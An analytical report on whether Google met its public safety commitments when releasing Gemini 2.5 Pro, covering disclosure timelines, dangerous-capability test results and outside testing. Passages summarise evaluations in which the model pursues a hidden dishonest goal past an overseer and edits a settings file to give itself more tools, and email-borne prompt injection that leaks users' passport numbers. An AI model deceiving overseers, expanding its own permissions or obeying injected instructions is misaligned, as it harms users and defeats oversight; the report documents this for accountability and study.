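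California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's rules, while Google appears to rely on the Frontier Safety Framework, according to the GovAI commentary. SB 53 was not yet in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, under version 2.0 of the framework.

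## What safety information did Google publish for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without publishing any safety test results. It published a short model card 22 days later but left out the results of its tests for severe dangers, which it added on April 28. Google did not describe the work of outside testers until June or name any of them until August.

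| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 0 |
| Before April 3 | Google extends it to all free users | Fewer than 9 |
| April 2 | A spokesperson says a report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| April 3 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no model card because the release is experimental | 9 |
| April 16 | Google publishes the first model card | 22 |
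| April 28 | Google adds the results for severe dangers | 34 |
| May 9 | Google updates the card for a new version of the model | 45 |
| June | Google publishes a technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family | About 12 weeks |
| June 27 | Google updates the card to mark general availability | 94 |

Most of these dates appear in an August 2025 article by TIME or in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI says anyone could use the model for free from the first day, while TIME says Google rolled it out to free users some days later. Both may be right, because Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) lists two ways to use the model at launch: Gemini Advanced, a paid subscription, and AI Studio, a Google website for developers that did not require one.

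Reports also disagree about the length of the first model card, which Fortune put at six pages and TIME at eight. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, so TIME's count is correct. The last page holds only the end of a list, which probably explains Fortune's count.

### The "experimental" defense

On April 2 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it, through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In assurance evaluations, staff outside the team that built the model test it with questions they keep secret from the developers.

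Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing model card the next day in TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). She said Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, a limited release that Google uses to collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch. She said Google would publish the card when the model launched in production.

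This argument is partly reasonable. A card for a model that will change within weeks soon goes out of date, and Google released a new version in early May and had to revise the card. Google also published the first card about two months earlier than it needed to under Doshi's explanation.

But days before Doshi spoke, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, so the release was not limited in any ordinary sense. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", TIME reported. Fewer people must have actually used the model, but Google was clearly trying to increase that number. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that by mid-April the company was also making the model widely available to American college students.

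Google also advertised the model as a finished achievement, claiming it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". People are more likely to rely on a model if its developer calls it the best available.

The "Experimental" and "Preview" labels also referred to the same model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states in a footnote to its May 9 edition that the "Preview" model in the earlier card was the "Experimental" model of March 25. Google had therefore published a card for a model it had earlier considered too experimental for one. It may have needed the three weeks to write the card, but that would be a reason to start the card earlier or release the model later.

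### What the first card contained

The April 16 card gave far more detail about the model's abilities than about its safety. A full-page table compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with rival models on 12 benchmarks, though each benchmark had scores for only some of the rivals. The safety results were five numbers from automated tests, all relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model.

The model's rate of violating Google's content policies was lower than its predecessor's by 3.6 percentage points in response to text, 2.1 points across several languages and 4.2 points in response to images. The tone of its refusals had improved by 5.7 points, and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe had improved by 12.6. Google did not give the underlying rates, so readers could not tell whether the model broke the rules once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.

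In the rest of the safety section, Google said that specialist teams had attacked the model to find weaknesses, that assurance evaluations had found "low violation rates", and that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council had made the release decisions. It said the model's main safety limitations were refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy".

Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the evaluations it had run but reported no results from them, so readers could not tell whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It did not mention outside testers or governments. Google wrote in the card that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", and published it 12 days later.

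Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that experts quickly objected to the gaps. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would follow "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave specialized versions of a model, such as one adapted for cybersecurity, without results of their own. A specialized version can behave very differently from the original.

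Even the five published numbers changed when Google rescored the March model in the May edition, using what it called new and improved evaluations. The improvement on text rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points, while the improvement on images fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. The gain in following instructions fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google was honest in warning readers not to compare the new figures with the old ones, but the changes show how much the results depended on its choice of questions and on the software that graded the answers.

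### The tests for severe dangers

The April 28 update was much more informative. Google now reported on all four dangers covered by its framework. The table gives the March model's results from the May edition, after some corrections.

| Danger | Tests | Results | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry; open questions that experts assessed | Better than earlier models, but no consistent help with the hardest steps | Not reached |
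| Cyberattacks | Older set of hacking challenges | Solved 75 of 76 easy, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard | Reached, for help with high-impact attacks |
| | Newer set of hacking challenges | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard | |
| Automated AI research | Five research programming tasks | Average score of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human solution | Not reached |
| Deceptive models | Five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness | Solved 2 of 5 and 2 of 11 | Not reached |

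Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level for any of these dangers.

**Weapons.** Experts asked open questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, posing as different kinds of attackers with different equipment. Some answers were precise and "potentially actionable", but the model could not reliably guide someone through the steps where such projects usually fail. Google left open-ended testing on chemical weapons to outsiders.

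In each cyberattack challenge, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The newer set covers finding out about a target, building hacking tools, using them and staying hidden. The hard challenges are at the level of an experienced security professional. The May edition gives the size of the newer set as 50 challenges, but the totals in its table add up to 48, the figure Google used in June.

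The model crossed the alert threshold for significantly assisting high-impact attacks. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level itself, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. It reported no limit on who could use the model in the meantime.

The concern was justified, because by June a later version had solved six of the 12 hard challenges, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded. It had given other models only 10 to 30 attempts, so some of the apparent progress may come from the extra tries. But real attackers can also try repeatedly, so a low success rate is not very reassuring.

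**AI research.** Each task would take a skilled person several hours. In one, the model had to speed up a training program without changing its result. A score of 0 matches the poor solution Google supplied as a starting point, and a score of 1 matches a good human solution. The May edition said the model averaged 10 to 30 percent of expert performance, which seems to contradict the score of 0.73. The lower figure probably describes a typical attempt and the higher one the best of several, since Google had recalculated the score using a method that favors the best runs.

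In June Google reported that the model's best runs scored between 50 and 125 percent of the best human solutions. The model still had not crossed the alert threshold, which Google had set above human performance because it considered short, self-contained tasks unusually easy for AI.

**Deception.** Google tested stealth by giving the model a dishonest goal and checking whether it could pursue that goal without arousing suspicion. For example, the model might handle customer complaints and have a chance to break the company's rules while an overseer watched. Google tested situational awareness by checking whether the model could work out enough about its own setup to change it. The model did best on a task that required editing a settings file to give itself more tools, succeeding in 46 percent of attempts. It failed all 50 attempts at eight of the 11 awareness tests.

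### Was the report late, or were the tests missing?

Bankston saw two possible explanations for the thin first card. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until it released the model to all users. TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to all its free users, which weakens the second explanation.

The evidence suggests that Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for everyday harms before releasing it but reported on the tests late. Google said on April 2, through Doshi on April 3, and in the first model card that it had run these tests before the release. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but the later documents don't contradict it.

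It is less clear whether Google tested for severe dangers before release. The best evidence that it did is the first card, which lists the framework tests among the evaluations Google ran "prior to release." But the spokesperson's statement of April 2 had named only development and assurance evaluations. In the May edition, Google dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework tests from the list to their own section, which says that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" a critical level.

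Google would have had less need to rely on Gemini 2.0 if it already had complete results for the new model. But the changes may be only edits, and Google did not date the tests, so the question remains open.

Relying on the previous model's results was not necessarily reckless, because a model that stays under Google's alert thresholds gives some assurance about its successors until the next round of tests. The method worked this time, since Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed one alert threshold but no critical level. But it depends on abilities improving fairly smoothly, and Google described the improvement over Gemini 2.0 Pro as marked "across the board".

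The timing of the cyber tests matters most. If Google ran them before March 25, it knowingly released a model that had triggered a warning and failed to disclose this to the public for 34 days. If it ran them afterwards, there was a gap in its testing, because it learned of the warning when hundreds of millions of people could already use the model. Neither case shows that the release was dangerous, because the model was still below the critical level.

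Critics have not always distinguished between failing to test a model and publishing the test results late. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Her comparison fits a company that skips its tests. If Google's account is true, it acted more like a carmaker that runs crash tests but publishes the results after the cars are on the road. Buyers would still have good reason to complain, since they could not use the results when deciding whether to drive.

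Google could delay a release for tests when it chose to. In its May 2025 blog post *Gemini 2.5*, Google announced a stronger reasoning mode called Deep Think and said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and consult safety experts. It had announced no such delay for the March model.

### What the June report added

The *Gemini 2.5* technical report covered everyday harms and security in more depth than any of the cards. Google used other Gemini models to generate requests that might make the new one misbehave. Under these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced dangerous content 24.3 percent of the time, compared with 43.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ordinary users would see a much lower rate, because the attacking models learned to find requests that worked. On Google's standard tests, though, violations in response to images were 1.8 points more frequent than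 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said none of them was egregious.

The report also covered attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in an email that Gemini reads for a user, telling it to send the attacker private information such as the user's passport number. Google tried three methods of writing these instructions on 500 simulated cases, and the most effective one succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more resistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro, against which the same method had worked almost every time. But this was still a serious weakness in a model that Google wanted people to connect to their own data, and the first card had not mentioned it.

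In 2018, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" called for developers to break down a model's results by group, and one of Google's results came close to this. Google found that its models were more likely to make unfounded guesses about people in pictures when those people had lighter skin, but it did not report the size of the difference.

### Who tested the model outside Google?

Google first mentioned "third party external testers" in the April 28 update, without naming them or saying whether a government was involved. In the June report, Google explained their work at some length and described them as civil society and commercial groups it had paid for their time, but still did not name them. The testers devised their own methods and wrote their own reports. Google's staff then rated the severity of the findings, and Google published only its own summary.

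Their findings broadly agreed with Google's:

- A group that studied deception found Gemini about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe that way.
- Cybersecurity testers found a marked increase in ability over Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- Specialists playing the part of attackers with chemical or biological weapons got detailed information in some scenarios, but found the steps too general to carry out.
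- Testers of nuclear and radiological risks found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on.

Other outside researchers looked at radicalization and threats to democracy, the only area where Google had no matching internal tests. The report does not include their findings.

The outside groups had several weeks with the model, but they tested the version labelled May 6, which came out six weeks after the public release. The tests described in the report therefore almost certainly came too late to affect the decision to release the model in March. Google acknowledged that the groups did not test the version it later made generally available. Their results could still influence the changes Google made between the May version and the final one, which Google said was the purpose of the tests.

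In August a Google DeepMind spokesperson named three groups to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Apollo specializes in testing whether models deceive their users, so it probably did the testing for scheming, but TIME did not report which group did what.

The spokesperson also said that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, the British government's testing body, but only after the release on March 25. In April, Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about this. It had given earlier generations of Gemini to the same body, according to Nolan and Kahn. Testing after a release can still uncover problems and improve the next version, but it comes too late for a government to warn the company before the public gets the model. Whether Google had promised governments that chance is part of the dispute over the Seoul commitments.

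### Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and earlier practice

Google had done better before, so it could not plead inexperience in 2025. It released a technical report with Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, and its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 described its outside testing program and gave results from its hacking tests.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, also weakens the "experimental" defense. Google had made it generally available in February 2025, so by Doshi's reasoning it should already have had a model card. But on April 3 it had none either, TechCrunch reported. The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore seems to have had less to do with a rule about experiments than with Google releasing models faster than it could document them.

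By Google's own measurements, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in that line, was less safe than the model it replaced, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on English text, other languages and images. The technical report compares both models with Gemini 1.5 Flash. On English text, violations fell by 12.7 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash but by only 8.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In other languages, they fell by 7.8 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash but rose by 1.1 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On images, they rose by 5.2 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 6.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

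Google said that Gemini 2.0 had refused too many harmless requests, so it had trained the 2.5 models to be more willing to answer. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the apparent losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor violations, mostly involving sexually suggestive or hateful material that users had explicitly requested, often for fiction. The scores for following instructions support this account, since they fell by 13.2 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and rose to 13.6 points above the old model with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that answers more requests will usually break more rules, but outsiders have only Google's word that the extra violations were minor.

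No outside group had tested either Flash model when Google wrote the report. Google reserved external testing for its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. That is a sensible way to look for severe dangers, but it works less well for everyday harms, which depend as much on how many people use a model as on how capable it is.

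## Did the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro break the Seoul commitments?

Google probably broke one of the Seoul commitments as written, because for five months it did not say whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other charges are weaker because they rely on the evident purpose of the commitments rather than their wording, which sets no deadlines and leaves much to each company's judgement. Critics have a better case that Google broke a more specific promise it made to the White House in 2023.

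### Three sets of promises

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness, and the results of adversarial tests. A company could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

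The G7 adopted the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023, and Google was among the companies that agreed to comply, according to Nolan and Kahn. The code calls for tests at several stages, "in particular before deployment", and for transparency reports on all new significant releases. But it describes itself as voluntary guidance, and it leaves companies to judge the risks and follow it in proportion to them.

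Google and 15 other companies agreed to the Seoul commitments on May 21, 2024, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. TIME and Fortune both wrongly put the summit in February 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated May 21, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms that world leaders met that day.

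The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents. It opens with a list of good practices that the companies promise to follow, including outside testing and a pledge to "publicly report" what their models can do, where they fall short and what people should use them for. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, and three of them matter most for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

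- Paragraph I: companies will assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, and should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VII: companies will be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI.
- Paragraph VIII: companies will explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks, if they are involved at all.

Companies may change their approach, but they have to give their reasons in public. (This is hard to square with Google's unexplained decision in September 2025 to drop the possible "hold" on dangerous models from its Frontier Safety Framework.)

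| | White House (July 2023) | G7 code (October 2023) | Seoul (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful overall than the industry's best | The most advanced AI systems | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| What to publish | A report for each new significant public release | A report for each new significant release | Capabilities, limitations and uses; how the company carries out the commitments |
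| Deadline for publishing | None | None | None |
| Outside testing | For all major public releases | One of the "appropriate measures" | Consider the results "as appropriate" |
| What a company may withhold | Dangerous capabilities, where disclosure would be irresponsible | Not specified for these reports | Details that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information |
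| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | None |

No regulator could enforce any of these commitments. PBS noted in 2023 that the White House commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools, and one result is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary questionnaire for companies. It received 25 reports in its first round, including one from Google.

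The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in early 2025. Google kept that promise, having published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. If companies face no consequences for failing to keep a promise with a deadline, a company that is a few weeks late on a promise without one risks little more than embarrassment.

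### The parliamentarians' letter

On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME and Fortune counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. They sit in both houses at Westminster and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign.

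The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public." They demanded that Google define a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models, and state which government agencies and independent groups tested each release and exactly when.

These requests are modest, which is surprising from a group that wants AI development to stop. None of them would require Google to delay a model, run another test or give anyone new access. They would mostly make it possible to tell next time whether Google had kept its commitments.

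The letter's signatories were less careful about what Google had already published. They complained that only a minimal model card had appeared, with no substantive detail on outside evaluations. That was true in April, but Google had since described the outside testers' methods and findings in its June technical report, and the letter doesn't mention this. In its background paper, PauseAI did acknowledge the later reports and objected more precisely that none of them named the testers or stated whether governments had been involved.

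### The replies from Google and the government

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public promises, including the Seoul commitments. The spokesperson added that Gemini 2.5, like Google's other models, had undergone rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the same statement.

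The statement is accurate, but it omits the timing, which was the subject of the complaint. A reader could easily take it to mean that the British government's testers had checked the model before the public got it. Google gave them the model only after the release, as it told TIME.

The British government had already declined to take a position. In June and July 2025, members of Parliament put three written questions to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, including one about how ministers would make sure that signatories honoured the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on July 7 that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. She did not say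 what the government would do if a company broke its commitments.

Another question called for an assessment of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro specifically. In her answer, also on July 7, Clark repeated the same two sentences and welcomed a recent Google framework on deception in AI models and the company's plans to publish safety cases, according to Parallel Parliament. She did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or give an assessment. She had given the same answer on July 2 to a request that ministers raise the matter with Google.

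Neither side can therefore claim the government's support. The government did not conclude in its answers that Google had complied, and it had reasons to avoid a quarrel. TIME noted that Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of the department, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. His government had since delayed its plans to regulate AI, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration.

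### Had Google deployed the model?

Paragraph I applies before a company deploys a model, but the Seoul text does not define "deploy". Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. If an experimental release is not a deployment, Google deployed the model in April at the earliest, and arguably only in June, when it announced that the model was generally available.

Google has not made this argument about Seoul, at least in the statements that TIME and Fortune printed. The argument would also be hard to reconcile with how Google uses the word "deployment". Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to the OECD questionnaire, says that "a gradual approach to deployment is a critical risk mitigation" and lists the stages as testing inside the company, release to trusted testers, and then release to a small portion of users. Since Google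 counts release to a small portion of users as a stage of deployment, offering a model to hundreds of millions should count too.

Google published that description on April 18, 2025, weeks after giving all its free users access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarians were right that a model anyone can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", and the missing definition does not excuse Google.

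### Did Google assess the risks first?

PauseAI distinguished between breaking the spirit of a commitment and explicitly violating it. On paragraph I, it accused Google only of breaking the spirit, by publishing its first safety report almost a month after the release and omitting outside tests from it.

This is an odd reason, because paragraph I is about assessing risks, which a company can do thoroughly without publishing anything. The late report matters here only as a sign that the tests may also have been late. Google says it ran them before the release, and for everyday harms, nobody has produced evidence that it didn't.

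For severe dangers, Google may have relied on its results for Gemini 2.0 instead of finishing new tests before the release. If so, it could still argue that it kept its promise to "assess the risks", which is looser than the "safety tests" in the parliamentarians' paraphrase, because a forecast based on the previous model is a kind of assessment. It would be a poor one, though, since paragraph I of the commitments also says that assessments should consider the model's capabilities, and Google described the new model as much more capable than the old one.

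The charge is stronger on outside evaluations. Google does not appear to have had any outside results on Gemini 2.5 Pro when it decided to release it, since all the known outside testing came later. The wording of paragraph I allows this, because companies "should" consider such results "as appropriate", and Google can say that it did not think them appropriate for an early version. But if outside tests were not appropriate for the strongest model Google had built, it is hard to think of a model for which they would be. No one has shown that Google broke paragraph I as written, but it did disregard the purpose of outside evaluations.

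The text of the commitments does not plainly support the further claim, which critics sometimes make, that UK AISI's lack of early access was a violation in itself. Paragraph I mentions a company's "home government", which the signatories defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google has its headquarters in California, so its home government is the US government, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. UK AISI could still count as an independent evaluator, or as one of the "other bodies" that the US government considers appropriate, but then the words "as appropriate" apply to it too.

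The idea that UK AISI should see models early goes back to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their models to tests before deployment. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. British officials must have known about the problem when Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit a month later, yet the text agreed there does not require companies to give UK AISI early access. The companies probably would not have signed a text that did.

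### Did Google tell the public enough?

The transparency charge combines two promises. Near the top of the text, the companies pledged to "publicly report" a model's capabilities, limitations and proper uses. In paragraph VII, they promised public transparency about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. TIME and Fortune both described the first promise as also covering risk assessments, but those come under the second.

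In Google's defense, it did publish what it had promised. The April and June documents together cover capabilities, limitations and tests for severe dangers, and neither promise has a deadline. Google could also argue that paragraph VII is about its general practice, which it had described in its Frontier Safety Framework and elsewhere, so it never had to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second defense is weak because paragraph I commits companies to assessing each model or system, and it is difficult to be transparent about an assessment without saying something about the model. The first defense fits the wording, but a promise to inform people loses most of its value if they get the information after they have acted. Users had Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34 days before they could learn that it had crossed one of Google's alert thresholds for hacking.

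The commitments allowed Google to withhold details that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information. Google did not claim this exception in its public statements, and the claim would have been awkward because it eventually published the results. Under the same paragraph of the commitments, companies should share anything too sensitive for the public with trusted parties such as their home governments. Nolan and Kahn asked Google in April whether the US AI Safety Institute had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer.

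The wording of paragraph VII therefore narrowly permits what Google did. But a company that took the paragraph's purpose seriously would have published the results with the model, or at least announced a date for publishing them.

### Did Google explain who had tested the model?

PauseAI used the word "explicitly" only for paragraph VIII, which it said Google violated by not stating whether governments were involved in the tests, even when reporters asked. The words "if at all" in paragraph VIII support PauseAI's claim, because a company may answer that no outsider was involved, but it still has to answer.

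Google's best defense is that its G7 report of April 18 explained how outsiders take part in testing. Google wrote that independent groups design their own tests and report to its staff and governance groups from time to time. Some work on the tests full-time and others for a day or two a week. A "government body" had been among those that tested Gemini 1.5. Paragraph VIII refers to "the process" of assessing a company's "models and systems", in the plural, so it can be read as requiring only a general account like this one, which Google gave within a month of the release. Google did not use this defense in the replies that TIME and Fortune printed, and PauseAI did not address it.

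But the account was out of date when Google gave it. Someone who read in April that a government body had tested Gemini 1.5 would assume that one had also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. In June Google described its outside testers as civil society and commercial groups, which suggested that no government had been involved. Google did not say until late August, when the parliamentarians' letter was about to appear, that UK AISI had received the model after its release. A general explanation is fine while it remains true of the company's newest model. Once it no longer is, a company that has promised to explain needs to correct it, particularly when reporters ask about that point.

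Google was therefore probably in breach of paragraph VIII as written until August. PauseAI overstated the case by calling the violation explicit, since the text does not explicitly require an explanation for each model. The August replies still did not disclose whether the US government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Did the letter overstate the case or understate it?

AI safety researchers argued about this online when the letter came out. One critic of the letter, who generally wants companies to publish more about their tests, doubted that Google had broken any commitment. He pointed out that a promise to report capabilities publicly does not require a company to do so on the day of release. He also thought the letter picked the wrong target, because Meta and xAI were far worse and Google was at worst third best at publishing its test results. He believed most of the risk comes from models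 that companies use internally, so he did not think a public release was an especially good time to demand a report.

Others replied that people who hear a company promise to report will assume it means in time to be useful. They said Google could have promised to publish within two months of a release if it had wanted leeway. They also argued that the letter was too mild. To them, the worst fact was that UK AISI had no access before the release, which Google confirmed to TIME. They considered early access a large part of the reason for having such a body, and they took its absence as a sign that no other outsider had early access either. Google's June report supports that inference, because the outside tests it describes used the May version. After reading PauseAI's background paper, the critic accepted that on balance Google had not fully complied, though he said he might not care much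 about these particular commitments.

They also disagreed about the deadline. The critic preferred one month after release to release day, because he feared that a tighter deadline would rush the tests and force safety staff to work on the wrong things. Under his rule, the first model card, at 22 days, would have been on time, and the results for severe dangers, at 34 days, would have been slightly late. But his rule depends on the company having done the important tests before release and needing the month to write them up. Outsiders could not confirm that Google had done those tests before release.

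The complaint that Google was singled out is fair, but it doesn't affect whether Google broke its promise. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card, and xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had chosen Google because DeepMind is in London. He wanted "real regulation" and said voluntary commitments "are just not working".

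### The stronger ground

The White House commitments avoid several of the weaknesses that helped Google under the Seoul text. They require reports for "public releases", a term less open to dispute than "deploy". Each release needs its own report, so Google can't reply that a general account is enough. The report must also include safety evaluations and adversarial test results, and Google's first model card had little on either.

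Google also promised more on outside testing in 2023 than it did in Seoul. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" within scope, without Seoul's qualifier "as appropriate". In its introduction to the 2023 commitments, the White House listed outside testing as part of a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public".

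Google could argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside the promise, which covers only models stronger than the industry's best. That could mean the best models of July 2023, which Gemini 2.5 Pro easily surpassed, or the best at the time of each release. Even on the second reading, the argument would be hard to make, because Google had advertised the model as the leader on common benchmarks. When OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, it could at least argue that this was "not a frontier model" because some of its other models did better, but Google could not say the same of its flagship.

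The White House changed the scope of its voluntary commitments when eight more companies signed in September 2023, limiting it to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Google had signed the earlier wording, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would be covered under either version.

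The voluntary commitments still applied in March 2025, so Google also can't be excused on the grounds that its promise had lapsed. President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone". By their own terms, they applied until federal regulation replaced them, and none had.

The White House text also sets no deadline, so Google can still say that it eventually delivered the reports. That defense is weaker here, because a report on whether a model is fit to deploy should exist before the company deploys it. Google had a major release in public use for 34 days without the report it had promised for such releases. This breached the promise as ordinarily understood, though a strictly literal reading of the text could still support Google.

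Kevin Bankston, the AI governance specialist who criticized the first model card, cited the White House and G7 promises when he complained to Fortune in April that labs' safety reports were not keeping pace with their releases. British parliamentarians had an obvious reason to prefer the Seoul text, since their government had helped negotiate it.

Google's record under the White House commitments had been fairly good until then. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Google was among the top six, which all scored at least 60 percent, compared with an average of 53 percent. But none of the 30 indicators covered timing, so a company that published its safety results a month after release would have scored the same as one that published them on the day.

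## What did Google publish with the models that followed?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card came 22 days after the model's release, but Google published safety documents for later models much faster. Those for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon were out by the day the public got the model. The documents also grew from a card with no results on severe dangers in April 2025 to a 217-page report in October 2026. There is much less evidence that a test result changed a release. The best example is Argon, which Google first gave only to selected cyber defenders.

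| Model | First public access | Safety documents | Lag in days | Outside testers named | UK AISI access before release | Danger levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Card, August 1; length unknown | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Alert thresholds for cyber and CBRN reached; critical CBRN level not ruled out at first, ruled out later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Card (8 pages) and report (25 pages), same day | 0 | Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode | Yes, according to an MP | Alert threshold for cyber reached; no critical level reached |
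| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | Card with a short summary; date and length unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alert threshold for cyber reached; critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | May, August and September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 (selected cyber defenders from September 30) | Card (14 pages) and report (217 pages), October 13 | 0 (13 for the defenders) | Unknown | Unknown | Not ruled out that the model is approaching the critical levels for cyber and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth |

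### Were the reports on time?

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1. The model came out that month, so the card cannot have been late.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. At 13:16 Central European Time that day, a few hours before the launch, somebody posted a copy of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and noted that Google had published the card and then withdrawn it. The slip shows that Google had written the card before it released the model. The longer report on severe dangers was also out on launch day, since The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* quoted from it. Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had waited 34 days for results of that kind.

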